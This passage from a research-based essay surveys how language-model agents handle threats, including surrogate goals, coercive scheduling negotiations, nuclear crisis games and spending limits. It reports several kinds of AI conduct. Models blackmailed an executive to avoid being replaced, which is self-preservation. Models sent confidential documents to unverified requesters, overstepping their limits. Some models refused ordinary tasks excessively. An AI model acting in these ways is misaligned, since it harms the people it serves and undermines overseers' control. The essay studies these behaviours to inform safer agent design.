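|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without | Large drops for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

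The ranking in the second column was the same for every model on which the researchers could compare the methods. Fine-tuning the translation step also gave better results than prompting. One exception to the three-step method's success was GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should not change how a model responds to ordinary threats. The fine-tuned models and the three-step method passed this test, with corrected differences below zero, but prompting did poorly. Responses to pointless threats also matter, because a model could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike just by ignoring what the threatener was threatening to do. Fine-tuning and the three-step method generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, while the effect of prompting varied from model to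 model.

To look for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 950 of them the fire was an accident, and in 266 someone planned to burn the money, often as performance art. The three-step method changed behaviour least, probably because a model that detects no surrogate threat follows its usual instructions. Fine-tuned models matched their responses to threats better but were more likely to treat burning money differently in other situations.

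Prompting also had side effects on unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, scored much lower on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. Prompting lowered some models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and it made GPT-4 far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. None of the methods changed the answers to those statements much.

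GPT-3.5 learned the surrogate goal better from its own earlier answers than from answers written by the more capable GPT-4. Training on its own answers may have done less to disturb how it usually responds. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned in April 2024, and the other models discussed are from around the same time, so the size of each effect may not apply to current models.

The experiment tested whether the target treated the two threats alike and behaved normally the rest of the time, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it.

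The scenarios also made translation easy, because each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart and the target could only give in or refuse. Real threats can be more complicated. If a rival threatens to run advertisements attacking a business, the owner can refuse and prepare a campaign to limit the damage, but it is not clear what his agent should do if the rival threatens to burn the advertising money instead. A threat may also harm a third person, who might intervene to stop it but would have no reason to care about the burning. In such cases researchers cannot simply check whether the agent gives the matching answer, so they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent with each kind of threat.

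## How language-model agents respond to threats, and what designers can change

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and can then act, for example by sending emails or making payments. If Bob has such an agent answer his letters, Alice only has to get the agent to give in.

### What someone can threaten

Alice can still threaten Bob's money or reputation, but she can also threaten the agent's work. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents depend on their tools, on completing tasks and on good performance scores, whether or not they can experience harm. Alice might threaten to cut off a database the agent needs, or to report the agent to get it suspended. She might also threaten a third party, such as one of Bob's customers.

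The agent may not weigh these harms as Bob would. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 and threatens to have the agent suspended for a day, which would cost Bob $500, so he should never pay. If training has made the agent treat an unfinished task as a $10,000 loss, it will pay whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance that she will follow through. The agent can also give too little weight to harm to third parties. If it counts only Bob's losses, it will give little weight to a threat to publish his customers' medical records. Designers therefore have to decide whose losses count, and how much, before they can say when the agent should give in.

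### A negotiation over a meeting

In the most direct test so far, Smith and colleagues had pairs of agents schedule a one-hour meeting for two team leads. Each agent was given its own team lead's calendar, with eight possible slots. Each team lead's favourite slot was already booked on the other's calendar, and exactly one slot was free for both. In ordinary negotiations, the agents always agreed on a slot and almost always compromised.

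The researchers then told one agent to get its favourite slot by coercion. It could put a permanent bad review on the other team lead's record, or report the other agent for misconduct, which might get that agent suspended. Its instructions forbade it to give up its favourite slot. It got that slot in 53.5% of 2,359 runs, while 44.7% ended with no meeting. The results depended heavily on which model was the target:

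| Target model | Threatener got its favourite slot | No meeting | Threatener's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | about 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% | about 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | about 0.80 |

The threatener scored 1 for a meeting in its favourite slot, 0.5 for another slot that suited it, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting. It scored about 0.5 by negotiating normally, so threats were worthwhile only against targets that gave in more than about half the time. When it threatened Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored less than a third of what it could have scored by negotiating normally.

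These figures probably overstate how often threats lead to deadlock. The researchers mistakenly stopped these negotiations after eight messages instead of the 12 they allowed elsewhere, and every run without a deal ended at that limit. If the target is scored in the same way, it also had little to lose by refusing except the bad review or the report, because it gets 0 whether it accepts a clashing slot or has no meeting.

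It is also unclear how much of the threateners' success came from the threats. In another version, one agent argued for its favourite slot without threatening anyone, and GPT-5.4 mini still gave in 62% of the time. Some of the agents told to coerce rarely made threats. Across all the study's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four of 2,240. Targets may therefore have been giving in to an opponent that would not change its position, rather than to the threats themselves, although threateners can still exploit that weakness.

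In separate tests, where the target had to approve or reject the other agent's work, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or lying.

### Threats over a shared resource

In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, that runs out if they take too much. For up to 12 rounds, they talk and then each decides how much to take. The researchers made one of the four uncooperative in one of six ways, including threatening the others to make them give up resources.

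When all four agents used GPT-4.1 mini and cooperated, the resource lasted all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average across the six kinds of behaviour. Threats did a middling amount of damage, less than taking as much as possible. Punishing others only for taking too much did the least damage, which fits the earlier distinction between extortion and retaliation.

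This experiment shows that one agent can ruin a group, but it is weaker evidence of how the other three respond to threats. The uncooperative agent followed a plan that also set how much it would take each round, so the resource could have run out even if everyone had ignored its threats. Some weaker models also failed when no agent made threats. Groups of cooperative agents using Mistral-7B, for example, exhausted the resource after one round on average.

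### Simulated nuclear crises

Models that give up a meeting slot may refuse to give up anything in another setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose what they would really do, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

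No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which they chose 6.9% of the time. Payne reports that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. Both sides were making threats, so credibility gave each of them more reason to act first, whereas in the theory of the one-off threat it makes the target more likely to give in.

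Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, its escalation typically peaked at 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, and it lost all four games. With a deadline, it typically peaked at 900 and won six of eight games. Opponents had often predicted that its restraint would continue. The deadline games also used different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

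We can't conclude from these games that the models never give in to extortion. Every game had a winner and a loser, and the models were playing national leaders, whom their training texts may seldom show backing down. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

### Threatening a model to make it work harder

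Some users threaten a model in the prompt, hoping to get better answers. Samancioglu (2025) collected 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, using six kinds of threat, and reports both harmful effects and improvements of up to 1,336%.

That figure is weak evidence that threats help. Three models, ten kinds of task and six kinds of threat make 180 combinations, with fewer than 19 responses each on average. The largest effect among so many small groups is probably partly luck. A small starting value can also produce a huge percentage, since a rise from 1 to about 14 is an increase of roughly that size. Even a real improvement would show only that threatening words change a model's writing, not that the model would hand over Bob's money to avoid a loss.

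### Models that make threats

Agents can also make threats. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. When the instructions also gave the models a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, none blackmailed him.

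The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make blackmail more likely and had closed off the honest alternatives, so the rates show what models can do under pressure, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which used its own prompts, Claude Opus 4 behaved coercively in no more than 3% of runs, Grok 4 in 4.5% to 7.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5% when the prompt had no special framing about trust. Prompts that described a trusting relationship reduced coercion, while prompts that described a distrustful one did not clearly increase it. The later Claude models in the scheduling study rarely threatened anyone even when told to, but that was a different test, and the model had much less at stake.

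Bob should care about this even if he only wants protection, because an agent that answers Alice's threat with blackmail could make him criminally liable.

### Design choices that experiments bear on

**A fixed refusal policy or case-by-case judgement.** A fixed policy saves the agent from estimating q under pressure, and it can deter threateners who know about it. The scheduling results support part of this argument, because threats against the target that usually refused were unprofitable. The results don't show that threateners would then stop threatening it, because the researchers had told them to coerce whoever they met.

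An agent with a fixed refusal policy refuses even when the threat is real and the harm would be enormous. Bob could make an exception for threats to people's lives, but extorters would then have a reason to threaten lives. The agent must also recognise what counts as a threat. In a forthcoming paper, Karbing, Torr and Hammond study how language models tell threats from offers. Until there are good results on this, a refusal policy is safest for narrow cases that are easy to recognise, such as demands for money to prevent the release of stolen data.

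Writing the policy into a prompt may not be enough. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving models a surrogate goal, and prompting worked worst. These were older models, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably, but a rule that protects a lot of money should not depend on the model following its prompt.

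**Checking that a threat is real.** Software can often check a claim faster than Bob could, but agents don't reliably check unless prompted. In another of Anthropic's experiments, every model at least sometimes sent confidential documents to someone who claimed to work for a rival company, even though the model had no specific evidence that the claim was true.

A target that resists threats can still be easy to deceive. When Smith and colleagues allowed one agent to lie about its team lead's calendar and commitments, the lying agent got its favourite slot in 69.7% of runs, with far fewer failed negotiations than under coercion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to 53% of these agents, compared with 13% of the coercive ones. Seeing which of the other team lead's slots were free could have helped it catch some of these lies, but would have given that person less privacy. Checking a threat carries a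 different risk, because if the agent asks Alice to prove that her button works, she may do so by destroying some of Bob's money.

Bob can require the agent to ask him before giving in to a threat. He may know things the agent doesn't, and Alice can no longer profit by persuading the model alone. In Anthropic's scenario, the emails implied that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and the researchers say that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. An agent that can always reach somebody should therefore be less likely to do something desperate.

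Alice can respond by setting a deadline too short for Bob to answer, so the agent's default when it can't reach him matters a great deal. Suppose Bob answers in time for half of all threats, and pays 60% of the time when he does. If the agent refuses whenever he is late, Alice gets paid 30% of the time, just below the third she needs to break even. If it pays whenever he is late, she gets paid 80% of the time, and she can raise this to 100% by shortening the deadline further. Refusing by default removes her reason to hurry him, but costs Bob $10,000 when a real threat arrives while he is asleep.

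Nobody has tested this arrangement against extorters. But Payne's games suggest that designers should test agents with and without deadlines, because a model that is cautious when it has time may behave very differently under a deadline.

### Design choices that rest mainly on theory

**Publishing the policy.** A refusal policy deters only threateners who know of it and believe it, so Bob has a reason to publish it. But extorters can then look for gaps in it. If Bob announces that his agent may pay up to $200, Alice will ask for $200. He could announce that it refuses threats and keep any exceptions secret, much as kidnapping insurers tell their clients to keep their coverage secret. But if threateners suspect secret exceptions, they will believe the announcement less.

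**Limits on what the agent can pay or concede.** A spending limit enforced by the payment system works even if a threat completely persuades the model. It also makes Alice's threat less profitable. If the most she can get is $200 and carrying out the threat still costs her $500, her break-even rate rises from a third to 71%.

She can get around a limit on single payments by making many small threats. If each costs her $50 to carry out, she breaks even when 20% of her $200 demands succeed. The limit should therefore cover the agent's total payments over a period, as well as concessions other than money, such as passwords, customer data or, in the scheduling test, an hour that someone has already booked. The drawback is that honest suppliers must wait for Bob whenever they need more than the limit allows.

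**Banning irrevocable commitments** would keep the agent out of commitment races and leave surrogate goals available. The scheduling study gives a small illustration of how inflexibility can prevent agreement. In all 2,062 negotiations that ended without a meeting, the agent trying to influence the other held on to its favourite slot to the end. But it was following instructions to hold out, so this doesn't show whether agents would bind themselves unprompted.

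A complete ban on binding commitments would also stop the agent from committing to refuse, and leave it exposed to opponents who face no such ban. A reasonable compromise is to let only Bob make binding commitments, and only before a particular threatener appears. He can then set up a device that blocks payments, but the agent can't commit him to a fight during a negotiation.

**Identical copies.** Thousands of people may use the same model, and Alice can use it too. If she knows the agent's instructions, she can run her own copy 1,000 times and estimate how often it pays, usually to within about three percentage points. This accuracy favours refusal policies, including graded refusal, because she can see that threatening an agent with such a policy would not be profitable.

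The same access lets her search for a weakness. Suppose any given wording of her threat works on one agent design in five. If every target uses a different design, only 20% pay, and she loses money. If they all use the same design, she can test wordings on her own copy, and she needs five attempts on average to find one that works on every target.

Designers can reduce this risk by giving agents different private instructions, or by having a second model review any decision to pay. Both take more work, and private instructions also make it harder for honest parties to predict what the agent will do. Variety also gives up two advantages of identical copies. When copies all refuse, a threatener who tries one learns that the rest will refuse too, so each refusal protects every user of that design. The developer can also fix a weakness in all of them at once. If the targets differ and Alice can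 tell them apart, she will choose the weakest. In the scheduling test, a threatener would have done this by avoiding Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Designers can make extorters easier to identify by having agents keep signed copies of the messages they receive. Owners can then report extorters to the police, and other agents can look up whether a threatener has followed through before. These records help less if an extorter can create a new identity for every threat. Tying each agent to a known owner would prevent this, but honest users would lose some of their anonymity.

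A shared blacklist that accepts accusations without evidence would let agents extort others by threatening to report them falsely. Sharing the signed messages would be safer, because anyone who relies on a report could check what the accused agent wrote. This would not help when an extorter makes the threat through a channel that leaves no record.
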